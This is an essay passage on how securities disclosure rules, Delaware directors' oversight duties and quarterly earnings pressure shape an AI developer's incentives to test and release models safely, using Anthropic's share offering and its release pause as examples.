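Securities law protects people who buy shares. A company has to disclose a danger if a reasonable investor would consider it important, which depends largely on how much it could cost the company. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion knows of a fault that will probably kill 20 people, and expects to pay $200 million in damages. Its lawyers might conclude that it doesn't have to tell investors, because the damages are only 0.02% of its value. They would be more worried about failing to disclose a fall in sales.

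If shareholders sue and win, the company compensates them for the fall in the share price, and the injured people get nothing from that suit. Under section 11, shareholders can't recover if the shares are still worth more than the offer price. Anthropic's shares were about 45% above the offer price on December 4, according to Fortune, so buyers in the offering had no loss to claim, even if the prospectus had left something out.

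Investors consider a company's mission partly as a factor in their returns. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 and expected to revise the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once it knew more about founder control and the status of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company can score well on such a measure for having a stable structure, whether or not that structure makes its models safer.

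Another type of shareholder suit deals more directly with safety. Under Delaware law, directors can be liable to their own company if they make no good-faith effort to monitor its most important risks. The Delaware Supreme Court applied this rule in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people and shareholders alleged that its board had no system for overseeing food safety. Two years later a Delaware judge let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. To settle, the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing rather than to the passengers' families, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with aviation safety experience.

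An AI developer's board could face the same kind of claim if it never asked for reports on dangerous models. The claim would probably fail if the board had received regular reports and still made a bad decision, because the rule makes directors liable only if they didn't try to supervise.

### Pressure from quarterly results

Investors can also push a listed company towards faster releases. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and more than half said they would delay starting a worthwhile project. Safety testing is also easy to cut, because the saving shows up in this quarter's results and the harm may come years later or never. In the formula for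 a rushed release, the prospect of missing an earnings target adds to *G*, the gain from launching early.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't replace the directors after a bad quarter, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose the board. But shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive to raise money for computing power and reduce the wealth of employees who own stock.

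Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced the company's pause in releasing new advanced models, so a stock market listing doesn't automatically make a company put its next quarter's results first. The high share price four days later suggests that investors tolerated the decision, though many other things can move a price. A pause long enough to reduce revenue for several quarters would test their patience more.
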